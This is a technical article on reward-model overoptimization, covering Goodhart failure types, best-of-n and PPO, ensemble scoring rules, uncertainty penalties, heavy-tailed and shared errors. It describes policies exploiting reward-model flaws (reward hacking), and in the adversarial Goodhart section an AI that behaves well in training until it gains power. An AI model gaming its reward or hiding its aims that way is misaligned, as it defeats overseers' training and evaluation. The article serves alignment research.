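# Uncertainty penalties against regressional and adversarial Goodhart effects in reward-model ensembles

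## Learned rewards, overoptimization and the kinds of Goodhart failure

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how good a person would judge the response to be. Developers use it in place of human judges when they train a language model or filter its output, since people cannot grade millions of responses. The score is a proxy and contains errors, so developers who optimize hard enough for high scores end up with responses that score well but are poor. One defence is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and subtract an uncertainty penalty from a response's score where the models' scores disagree. How well this works depends on the kind of error in the scores and on how that error came to affect the outcome.

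### From preference pairs to a score

Training starts from pairs. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y₂ preferred to y₁ | x) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the choices annotators made.

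The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the fit. This is harmless with a single reward model, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the lowest or median score across several models is meaningless if each model has its own zero point. The team, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, added a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

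### Selecting on the score and training on it

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-n. The language model, or policy, stays as it is; one draws n responses from it, scores them all and keeps the highest. The kept responses still follow a different distribution from the original ones, and the usual gauge of the difference is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between a response's new probability and its old one. For best-of-n it is at most

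log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to about 1.8 for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000 (in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Much of the literature took this expression for the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However large n becomes, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. For long texts, where any particular response is very improbable and n is moderate, the bound is close to exact.

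Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become likelier. Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty, so that the quantity to maximize is

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

with π the policy under training, π₀ the policy it started as, and λ the strength of the penalty. The optimum has a closed form: the new probability of each response is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). Every response has its old probability multiplied by an exponential of its score, and the multiplication is the same whether the score is right or wrong.

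*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of overoptimization. A policy has three possible outputs with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature, and it is highest for the third output, the worst of the three. On ordinary samples the reward looks informative, because it ranks the two common outputs correctly and the third rarely appears. As λ shrinks, the exponential moves probability onto the third output. Best-of-n has a milder form of the same weakness, because it picks the third output whenever that output is among the draws. The probability of this is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 28 percent with 16 draws and 73 percent with 64.

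The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the kind of text the reward model scores reliably. Eisenstein and colleagues note that it does not correct errors in the scores. It also holds the policy back where moving away from the initial policy would be a real improvement.

### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring how far a proxy reward diverges from true quality requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of responses, and human labels on that scale are too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of these labels for validation and used the rest to train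 proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies, by best-of-n and by PPO, and tracked the gold score.

The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. That last stage is overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

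where α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of its training data. In the best-of-n formula the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it began at twice that distance. The researchers had settled on this curve from runs of up to 1,000 draws; when they went on to 60,000, it still fitted, which makes it a prediction and not merely a description. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty did little. It raised the proxy score that a policy reached at a given divergence but not the gold score, so its effect resembled stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

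Researchers have since used the method and the curves widely. Eisenstein and colleagues also used a larger reward model to score policies optimized against smaller ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments replacing gold scores. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the fit is weak evidence for the curve's exact form. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the experiment as its standard reference for overoptimization.

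The gold standard in Gao and colleagues' synthetic setting is itself a reward model, which is an important limitation for work on ensembles. If the gold and proxy models make the same mistake, the mistake counts as quality. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models among the reasons their setting might not carry over to real ones, and they add that it leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

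### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The curves show that proxy and quality diverge, but they don't show why. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause this, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) restates them more formally. In the 2018 paper's set-up, a regulator cares about a goal G but sees only a metric M, and keeps the states where M exceeds a threshold.

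Regressional Goodhart requires only that the measure M equal the goal G plus random error. Selecting for high M then selects for high error as well as high G. If a reward model scores sixteen summaries of nearly equal merit with random error, the top-scoring summary will rank first largely because of its error.

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the link between M and G. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. The longer answer may always be the better one in the training pairs, and the reward model then extends this rule to lengths at which extra words no longer help. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The learned relationship may have been too simple all along, with an error too small to notice in the familiar range, or the true relationship may be different in the new region.

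Causal Goodhart arises when the metric and the goal are correlated but the metric does not cause the goal. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to reward length, and a policy can then raise its score by padding its answers without improving them. Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the problem disappears when one samples cases with a high metric instead of intervening to raise it. By that test, best-of-n should be largely safe, because a long answer that the policy produced on its own probably is more informative. Reinforcement learning is vulnerable because it can teach the policy to pad.

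In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own goals knows that the regulator will select on M and arranges for a high M to coincide with what the agent wants. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the regulator's metric is G plus an error X, and the agent favours states in which both X and its own payoff are large. The regulator then picks states with a high metric, which tend to have a large X, and so delivers the agent's payoff. Garrabrant's example for AI is a system that behaves as people wish in every training case because it lacks the power to do otherwise, and stops once it has that power. A reward model that scores only the training cases would give such a system the maximum score.

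Gao and colleagues use this taxonomy to interpret their own curves. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is the gain in proxy score multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, expected quality rises by half as much as the proxy score. Regressional Goodhart of this sort, which they connect with α, makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy but can never make the gold score fall. The gold score did fall, so there must have been another effect, and they expect that extremal Goodhart accounts for most of β. They think causal effects would look much like regressional ones in their data. They exclude adversarial Goodhart on the grounds that their GPT-3-series models were not capable of adversarial strategies, and they caution that the scaling laws may break down for systems that are.

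Garrabrant's practical advice differs sharply between regressional and adversarial Goodhart. If only regressional Goodhart is present, he recommends still taking the option with the highest proxy score, because it remains the best bet even though its true value will fall short of that score. One can also look for a proxy that tracks the goal more closely, or use a second proxy with independent errors to learn what the chosen option is really worth. He offers much less against adversarial Goodhart. Keeping the proxy secret may work against adversaries of limited ability, but secrecy is hardly possible in reinforcement learning, where the proxy score is the training signal. His other suggestion, which he calls "not a good plan", is to choose a proxy so simple, and optimize it so hard, that an adversary has no room to add anything.

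The advice for regressional Goodhart also has an exception. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider errors that are independent of quality but heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If only responses above a threshold score are kept, then as the threshold rises without limit, expected quality falls back to that of an unselected response (under some further conditions on the tails), because an extremely high score almost always comes from an extremely large error. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee protection against this, because some policies reach arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the starting policy and are no better than it. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, harder optimization keeps increasing expected quality. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 chatbot responses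 with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

### What counts as adversarial

Adversarial Goodhart is defined as requiring an agent that has goals and knows about the metric. A language model in ordinary training need not have either, so the definition, taken literally, does not apply. PPO raises the probability of whatever scored well, including outputs that scored well because of a flaw in the reward model. The result can still look much like the work of an opponent, since training finds the flaws and concentrates on them. Eisenstein and colleagues call the situation "semi-adversarial", which is fair, though the term does not settle which of Garrabrant's categories it belongs to.

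In a related objection, a reader on the forum where the taxonomy appeared argued that the adversarial category is too broad to be of much use, and that it is defined by agents rather than by statistics, as the others are. The reader also suggested that regressional Goodhart may not be an instance of Goodhart's law. If taller players are better at basketball on average, choosing players by height gives an imperfect team, but height was already an imperfect measure before anyone used it, and using it has not made it worse.

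Both complaints have some merit. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the relationship between goal and proxy, and that relationship does not collapse under well-behaved noise. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, reserves the term "proxy failure" for cases in which true utility eventually falls as the proxy is maximized, which would also exclude the simple regressional case. But the objection assumes that higher scores continue to mean higher expected quality, and heavy-tailed noise alone breaks that assumption. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post on the same mathematics, explicitly treats this failure as regressional. So regressional error is often benign, but its definition does not guarantee that.

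The adversarial category is broad because, as Manheim and Garrabrant note, an adversary works through the other mechanisms: it can push the system into extreme regions, make the noise worse, or intervene on causes. Calling a failure adversarial therefore identifies what drives it, but not how the proxy fails. For reward models, it is clearer to set agency aside and distinguish chance error from sought error. Chance error is in the scores whether or not anyone searches for it, and selecting for high scores favours it along with quality. Sought error arises when an optimizer, whether a scheming agent or plain gradient descent, follows the score towards responses that the reward model overrates.

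Kwa and colleagues' measurements show how far apart the two can be. Besides sampling, they ran a search that altered sequences token by token to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored about 2.2, compared with a base of 0.3, but its log-probability under the chat model was around −1,340, so no feasible number of ordinary draws would have produced it. Most cases lie between these extremes, and the same flaw can be either kind of error. The 2-percent output in the earlier example is a chance error when someone draws four responses, but it becomes a sought error if they train the policy until it produces little else.

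### Whether an error is sought and whether it is shared

Errors in an ensemble also differ in how many members make them. A member-specific error belongs to one reward model, while a shared error, or blind spot, appears in all of them, in the same direction and on the same response. In practice, errors can be partly shared. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built from the same pretraining run tend to overrate the responses that the others score highest. An uncertainty penalty responds to disagreement, so it can act directly only on errors that the members do not share. Either kind of error can occur whether or not an optimizer searched for it.

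Chance errors specific to one ensemble member show up when different models pick different winners from the same ordinary samples. Eisenstein and colleagues had pairs of reward models choose the best of sixteen responses. Pairs from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time, although their accuracy on held-out preference data was nearly the same. Some of those disagreements were presumably between equally good responses, but others involved mistakes. They also show an off-topic reply that one model scored positively but the ensemble as a whole marked down.

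They also show a chance error shared by every member, or at least an error that can do harm without any search. The example is a wordy reply that doesn't answer the question but that every member rated as good. If such a reply is among a few ordinary samples, best-of-n may well select it, whichever member does the scoring.

When reinforcement learning runs against a single reward model, the policy learns to exploit errors specific to that model. In the same study, the policy became closely fitted to the reward model used to train it. As training went on, the reward models agreed less and less about how to rank the policy's outputs, most of all when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different pretraining runs. In this case, optimization itself increases the disagreement that an uncertainty penalty relies on.

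An ensemble does not help when the policy exploits an error that all the members share. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to write summaries that are factually consistent with a source document. A short summary without numbers makes few claims that could be wrong. The policies quickly began to write shorter summaries and leave out numbers, whether the reward came from a single member of the ensemble or from the whole ensemble.

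## What averaging and uncertainty penalties do to chance error

Averaging the scores of ensemble members partly cancels chance errors that differ between members, so these errors are easier to deal with than shared ones. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement is a separate step that improves the choice of response only when some scores are less reliable than others.

### Five ways to combine the scores

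Suppose k reward models give a response the scores r₁, …, rₖ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning these into a single number:

mean: r̄ = (1/k) Σ rᵢ

worst-case optimization (WCO): min rᵢ

uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO): r̄ − c · v, where v = (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

Here v is the variance of the members' scores, and the coefficient c sets how heavily to penalize disagreement. A value of 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median and the mean minus the standard deviation, r̄ − √v. Both teams' standard ensemble had five members.

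The rules behave differently when one member is out of line with the others, as three invented responses show:

| | Members agree | One member far too high | One member far too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 3.5 | −0.2, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Minimum (WCO) | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| UWO, c = 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
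| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The mean ranks the response with the inflated 3.5 above the one on which the members agree. Coste and colleagues point out that one faulty member can pull up the mean, so it is not a conservative rule. All the other rules reverse this order.

The right-hand response is probably the best of the three, since four of the five members rate it near 2. The minimum ranks it last, and the mean minus the standard deviation ranks it second. Variance is the same whether the odd score is too high or too low, so a variance penalty also lowers the scores of good responses that one member happens to underrate. The median ignores a single odd score on either side, but it is not an uncertainty penalty, because it doesn't fall when the members disagree more.

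WCO has no coefficient to tune, which Coste and colleagues count as a major advantage, though they add that its caution can cost performance.

### Putting the members on one scale

All these rules except the mean assume that the members' scores are comparable. They may not be, because the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt.

Suppose one member scores responses a and b at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and 1.5. The minimum is 0 for a and 1 for b, so WCO selects b. Adding 3 to both of the second member's scores doesn't change how well they fit the preference data, since the gap between them is still 1.5. But the minimum is now 2 for a and 1 for b, so WCO selects a. UWO with a coefficient of 0.5 also switches from b to a, because the constant changes how far apart the members are on each response. The mean selects b both times, because the constant raises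 the mean of every response to the prompt by the same amount.

The training term with which Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant is a small penalty proportional to

(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

where y⁺ is the preferred response of a pair and y⁻ the other. For a given gap between the two scores, the penalty is smallest when they are equal in size and opposite in sign, so every member learns to put its zero midway between the two responses. Reward models that learn from labels on single responses, such as ratings of toxicity or factual accuracy, have no free constant and need no correction.

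Gao and colleagues used a simpler adjustment, shifting each reward model's scores so that the initial policy's average was zero. This makes the curves of different models comparable, but it shifts a model's scores by the same constant on every prompt. A model's scores could still be too high on one prompt and too low on another, which is enough to distort the minimum across the ensemble.

The scale of the scores also matters, especially for UWO, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. In the table, UWO ranks the response that one member underrates above the one on which the members agree, by 1.19 to 0.99. If all the scores were twice as large, it would rank the agreed-on response higher, by 1.96 to 1.56. A coefficient of 0.5 therefore has no fixed meaning across ensembles. The mean minus the standard deviation avoids this problem because doubling the scores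 doubles both terms.

In principle, Bradley-Terry training fixes the units of a reward model's scores by tying every gap in score to a preference probability, but in practice a model can be overconfident. Gao and colleagues' labels ignored the size of the difference in gold score, so they rescaled their proxies afterwards to match the gold model's probabilities. This had no effect on their best-of-n results because, as *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows, best-of-n with one reward model depends only on how the model ranks the responses. Scale can affect the results of an ensemble, because stretching one member's scores gives that member more weight in the mean.

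### How much quality selection recovers from noisy scores

Once the scores are comparable, one can work out what chance error costs and how much of the loss averaging recovers. Let a response's quality q be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ_q², and let its score be s = q + e, where the error e is independent of q and normal with mean 0 and variance σ_e². By Bayes' rule the probability of quality q, given the score, is proportional to

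exp(−q²/2σ_q²) · exp(−(s − q)²/2σ_e²)

The exponent is quadratic in q, so this is again a normal distribution, and its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

−q/σ_q² + (s − q)/σ_e² = 0

and hence

E[q | s] = s · σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

This is the regressional Goodhart formula with which Gao and colleagues interpreted their curves.

Best-of-n selects the highest of n scores whose standard deviation is √(σ_q² + σ_e²). If mₙ is the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the response it selects has an expected quality of

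mₙ · σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

With 1,000 draws, mₙ is about 3.24. If both variances are 1, the winning score averages 4.58 and the winner's quality averages half of that, 2.29. A perfect scorer would reach 3.24. Five members with independent errors have an average error variance of 0.2 instead of 1, which gives 2.96, so they recover about 70 percent of the loss. The same calculation for other numbers of draws gives:

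| Draws | One member | Mean of five independent members | Perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.96 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 3.52 | 3.85 |

An ensemble of five reward models with independent errors, used to select from 100 responses, does as well as a single model used to select from 1,000. In practice, the models' errors are correlated, so the gain is smaller.

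Error as large as the differences in quality is realistic. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses this Gaussian model to relate a reward model's accuracy to the loss from optimizing against it. In the model, the probability of ranking a random pair of responses correctly is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. When error and quality have equal variances, ρ is 0.71 and the accuracy is 75 percent. Coste and colleagues' reward models reached between 60 and 75 percent on validation data. Those figures may understate how well the models track quality if the validation labels contain mistakes.

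Quality rises with the number of draws in every column of the table, so Gaussian noise of equal size on all responses doesn't by itself cause overoptimization. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that when quality and error are jointly normal, optimizing the proxy increases quality as long as quality has the larger variance, even if the two are correlated. If the error has the larger variance and a strong negative correlation with quality, selection can lower quality. Even then, quality doesn't rise and later fall as n grows, because under joint normality expected quality is a linear function of the score, so it either rises with every added draw or falls from the second draw onwards.

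### When a penalty adds something to averaging

If every response's score is equally noisy, the correct penalty is the same for all of them, and subtracting it changes no ranking. But an ensemble has to estimate the noise from a few members, and that estimate varies by chance. With five members whose independent errors each have variance 1, the mean has an error variance of 0.20. Subtracting half the variance of the members' scores raises this to 0.28. Subtracting their standard deviation from the mean gives about 0.29, as does using the median, and using the minimum gives 0.45.

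All of these are still far below a single member's error variance of 1. An experiment that compares WCO with a single reward model could therefore show a clear improvement even if the penalty did harm, because the benefit of using five models would outweigh the harm. Testing whether penalizing disagreement helps requires a comparison with the plain mean of the same members.

The case for a penalty begins with the optimizer's curse, which decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006. Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much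 as the truly best one, whose overestimate averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The proof doesn't require normal distributions or independent errors.

With three equally good options and independent normal errors, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates, and with ten it is 1.54. It shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than *The Optimizer's Curse* first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, traced the published figures to a faulty simulation. If the three options are truly worth −1, 0 and 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally published. The decision maker still picks the best option 73 percent of the time.

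Smith and Winkler also considered estimates whose errors are correlated across the options. Their example has two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the winner then looks better than it is. If the errors always coincide, the winner's estimate is right on average. Similarly, a reward-model error common to all responses to a prompt is harmless in best-of-n, like the constant that Bradley-Terry leaves undetermined. But an error that all ensemble members share on one particular response can change which response wins.

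Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation and choose by the resulting posterior mean. When all estimates are equally noisy, this lowers the decision maker's expectations but leaves the choice as it was. When the noise differs, the choice can change. Take a standard normal prior for quality, a response A with a score of 2.0 and an error variance of 0.25, and a response B with a score of 2.5 and an error variance of 2. The posterior mean is the score divided by one plus the error variance:

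A: 2.0 / 1.25 = 1.6

B: 2.5 / 3 = 0.83

B has the higher score, but A is the better choice. UWO also ranks A higher if the variance among members is used as the error variance. With a coefficient of 0.5, A gets 2.0 − 0.125 = 1.875 and B gets 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

UWO and the posterior mean do not always agree. If B had scored 3.0, UWO would have ranked it above A, by 2.0 to 1.875, even though B's posterior mean would have been only 1.0 against A's 1.6. For a given variance, the Bayesian correction is proportional to the score, whereas UWO subtracts a fixed amount. In best-of-n with many draws, the leading candidates have very high scores, so a UWO coefficient that works for a few draws can be too small for a thousand. The example also treats the ensemble as no more accurate than one member. The mean of five independent members has only a fifth of one member's error variance. With that lower variance,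 A still has the higher posterior mean in the original example, but only by 1.90 to 1.79.

Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy because someone has to supply the prior. This is less of an obstacle when there are many similar cases. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) uses a common normal prior for the effects of online product experiments and lets the amount of correction vary between experiments. In best-of-n, one can similarly use the scores of the other responses to the same prompt to estimate roughly how widely quality varies, after allowing for noise.

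Reward models seem to be noisier on some responses than on others, and a penalty can use this difference. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models with the same data and settings and found that they gave widely different scores to one short answer about who created Superman. They then analysed a policy that changes less where the noise is greater. They assumed that each score has independent Gaussian error with its own known variance, and proved that this policy is no more likely than one that ignores the variances to end up worse than the initial policy.

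They also ran a simulation with 1,000 possible responses. When the error variances ranged from 3 to 100, the variance-aware policy's returns had a standard deviation of 0.04, against 0.13 for the other policy, while the average returns were nearly identical, at 4.644 and 4.643. When the variances ranged only from 70 to 100, the two policies performed similarly. The variance-aware policy's returns may have varied less partly because it moved less from the initial policy, since the comparison keeps it within a smaller region around that policy.

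### When poor responses have the noisiest scores

A penalty can help more if the noise is greatest on poor responses, because the reassuring result for Gaussian noise then no longer holds. Gui and colleagues prove that if the size of the noise depends on quality, then as n grows, best-of-n converges on responses of the quality level with the noisiest scores. This happens because extreme scores come mostly from the group with the widest spread, even if that group has a lower average. In their simulations with noise that increased as quality fell, best-of-n quality rose and then dropped in four of six settings. After the largest drop, the selected responses were worse than random ones. A reward model can fail this way even if it does well on ordinary tests. In one of the failing settings, it ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

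A calculation shows how averaging and penalizing each affect chance error. Suppose half of a policy's responses have quality 1 and scores with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, while the other half have quality 0 and a noise standard deviation of 1.5. The table gives the average top score within each half. The penalty is half a single member's error variance, which we assume is known.

| | One member, 16 draws | One member, 1,000 draws | Mean of five, 1,000 draws |
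|---|---|---|---|
| Top good response, no penalty | 1.71 | 2.52 | 1.68 |
| Top poor response, no penalty | 2.14 | 4.56 | 2.04 |
| Top good response, with penalty | 1.59 | 2.39 | 1.55 |
| Top poor response, with penalty | 1.01 | 3.43 | 0.91 |

Without a penalty, the top poor response outscores the good response in every column, so averaging five independent members is not enough on its own. With the penalty and a single scorer, the good response leads after 16 draws but loses after 1,000, because the largest error grows with the number of draws while the penalty stays the same. Averaging and penalizing together keep the good response ahead at 1,000 draws, but would fail at some hundreds of thousands.

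A real ensemble would fail sooner because it has to estimate the variance, and five noisy members will by chance give similar high scores to some poor responses. Best-of-n favours those responses. Adding members makes this rarer if their errors are independent.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The calculations so far assume Gaussian errors, for which very large values are extremely rare. The heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied can cancel the benefit of selection. Under Gaussian noise, an error of 11 is far less likely than an error of 10, so a good response is a much more plausible explanation for a very high score than a slightly larger error. With a heavy tail, the slightly larger error is almost as likely, so a very high score is hardly any evidence of quality.

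Gui and colleagues calculate how best-of-n behaves as n grows when response quality has an upper bound. With Gaussian errors, the selected response's quality approaches the maximum. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls by a constant factor with each additional point of error, quality levels off between the average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average of an unselected response. In their simulations with up to 512 draws, quality peaked and then declined under the heaviest-tailed errors at every level of correlation between score and quality. A higher correlation delayed the peak and made the decline smaller.

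Kwa and colleagues' theorem about keeping responses above a threshold t has two conditions on the tails. The error must be subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, nearly all of it almost always comes from one of them. Quality above t must also be so much rarer than error above t that the ratio of their probabilities shrinks faster than 1/t as t rises. Their theorem that quality grows without limit requires the error's tail to fall by an ever larger factor with each additional point. Laplace errors don't meet that requirement, which fits the plateau that Gui and colleagues found.

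Kwa and colleagues prove their result on the KL penalty by constructing policies that make very high rewards more frequent. If a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the original policy, it exceeds 1,000 once in a billion responses. Changing the policy so that this happens once in a thousand responses raises the average reward by at least about 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. With larger thresholds, the same gain requires even less KL divergence. The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules them out.

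Whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open models. The scores from the smaller model, based on Pythia 1.4B, looked normally distributed. Those from Starling 7B-alpha were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The researchers measured scores rather than errors, though they argue that a light-tailed score makes light-tailed error very likely. The sample size is also a limitation. Gui and colleagues prove that the top fraction δ of the score distribution has almost no effect on best-of-n until n approaches 1/δ. Tens of thousands of samples therefore provide little information about responses that occur once in a million, and reinforcement learning can make such responses common.

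Gui and colleagues also looked for declines in public data, with 13 learned reward models, five tasks and 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by score were more often correct than the average response. The six exceptions were all in code generation. One model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with two draws and lost about 6 percentage points of correctness by 32. Three others did worse with any selection than with none, including Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters. Over modest numbers of draws, ordinary sampling rarely makes results worse, but the exceptions are serious and occur even with a large reward model.

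The scoring rule matters a great deal if heavy tails come from occasional large errors by single members. Suppose each of five members has an independent 1 percent chance of greatly overrating any response. Among 1,000 responses, about 49 will contain at least one such error, and these will rank highest by mean score if the error is large enough, because averaging only divides a single member's error by five. The median fails only if at least three members make the error on the same response, which happens about once in 100,000 responses. The minimum fails only if all five do, which happens about once in ten billion.

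UWO also protects strongly against chance error. If one of five otherwise agreeing members adds an error of size E, the mean rises by 0.2E and the variance by 0.16E². With a coefficient of 0.5, the response's score changes by 0.2E − 0.08E², so it rises by at most 0.125 and falls for any error above 2.5. The penalty is therefore most useful against large, isolated errors and least useful against small noise spread evenly across members, which averaging already handles well. This calculation assumes the other four members are right.

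### Label noise that members have in common

Errors in the training labels can lead ensemble members to share mistakes. Annotators often disagree, and Coste and colleagues imitated this by reversing 25 percent of the labels in one version of their experiment. With unlimited data, random reversals would do little damage because the ranking of responses would stay the same. A response that always deserves to win would still win 75 percent of its comparisons, though its lead in score would shrink to log 3, about 1.1 points. With limited data, a larger share of the labels is reversed by chance for some kinds of response than for others, and the reward model learns to overrate those kinds.

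Coste and colleagues trained all five members on the same data, including the reversed labels. The members differed only in the initial weights of the layer that produces the score and in the order of the examples. The spread of their scores therefore measures how much the scores depend on those two differences, and it can fail to reflect errors that come from the data. Adding more such members brings the mean closer to the score that training on this flawed dataset typically produces, which is not the same as true quality. Training each member on separate data would make the label errors independent, but Coste and colleagues decided against it because reward models trained on less data are less accurate.

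Still, some of the noise must have affected the five members differently. With the reversed labels, best-of-n overoptimized against the ensemble mean but not against WCO or UWO, which would be very unlikely if all five members had made the same errors.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes measuring label noise directly by having several annotators rate the same case. The method discounts the reward both where the annotators disagree and where an ensemble of value estimates disagrees. This would catch ambiguous cases that all ensemble members score alike, but not mistakes that all annotators make. Singha also assumes that greater uncertainty goes with a higher bound on the error. The reported reduction in reward hacking, up to 93.6 percent, comes from grid worlds and simulated robots with synthetic annotators, so it is weak evidence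 about language models.

In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed WARM, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models instead of their scores. This produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than one member. They claim that weight averaging also makes the reward more robust to inconsistent labels, because the averaged network keeps what all the training runs learned and dilutes what individual runs memorized. That argument applies to label noise that affects each run differently. If all the runs learn the same distortion from the same reversed labels, the distortion survives weight averaging, just as it would survive averaging the scores.

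Weight averaging also works only for models that start from the same pretrained network, and such models tend to share errors. It produces one network with one score, so there is no disagreement to penalize. Applying WCO or UWO would require keeping the original members too, which would give up the computational savings.

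## Errors that every ensemble member shares

Reward models that start from similar networks and learn from similar labels share many errors, and neither averaging their scores nor penalizing their disagreement removes those errors.

### Splitting the error in two

Write the score that member j gives a response as

s_j = q + c + u_j

Here q is the response's quality, c is the shared error and u_j is the error specific to member j. Suppose that c and all the u_j are independent, with mean zero and variances σ_c² and σ_u². Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this model to work out which errors an ensemble leaves open to exploitation. The mean of J members is s̄ = q + c + ū, where ū is the average of the member-specific errors, so the mean has an error variance of

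σ_c² + σ_u²/J

Averaging over J ensemble members divides the member-specific variance by J but leaves the shared error unchanged, because that error is the same in every member.

Disagreement depends on how far each score lies from the mean:

s_j − s̄ = u_j − ū

Quality and shared error are the same for every ensemble member, so they cancel when the variance of the members' scores is computed. With J members, that variance is on average σ_u² · (J − 1)/J, where σ_u² is the variance of the error specific to each member. It doesn't depend on σ_c², the variance of the shared error. A penalty on disagreement therefore acts only on member-specific error, which averaging already reduces.

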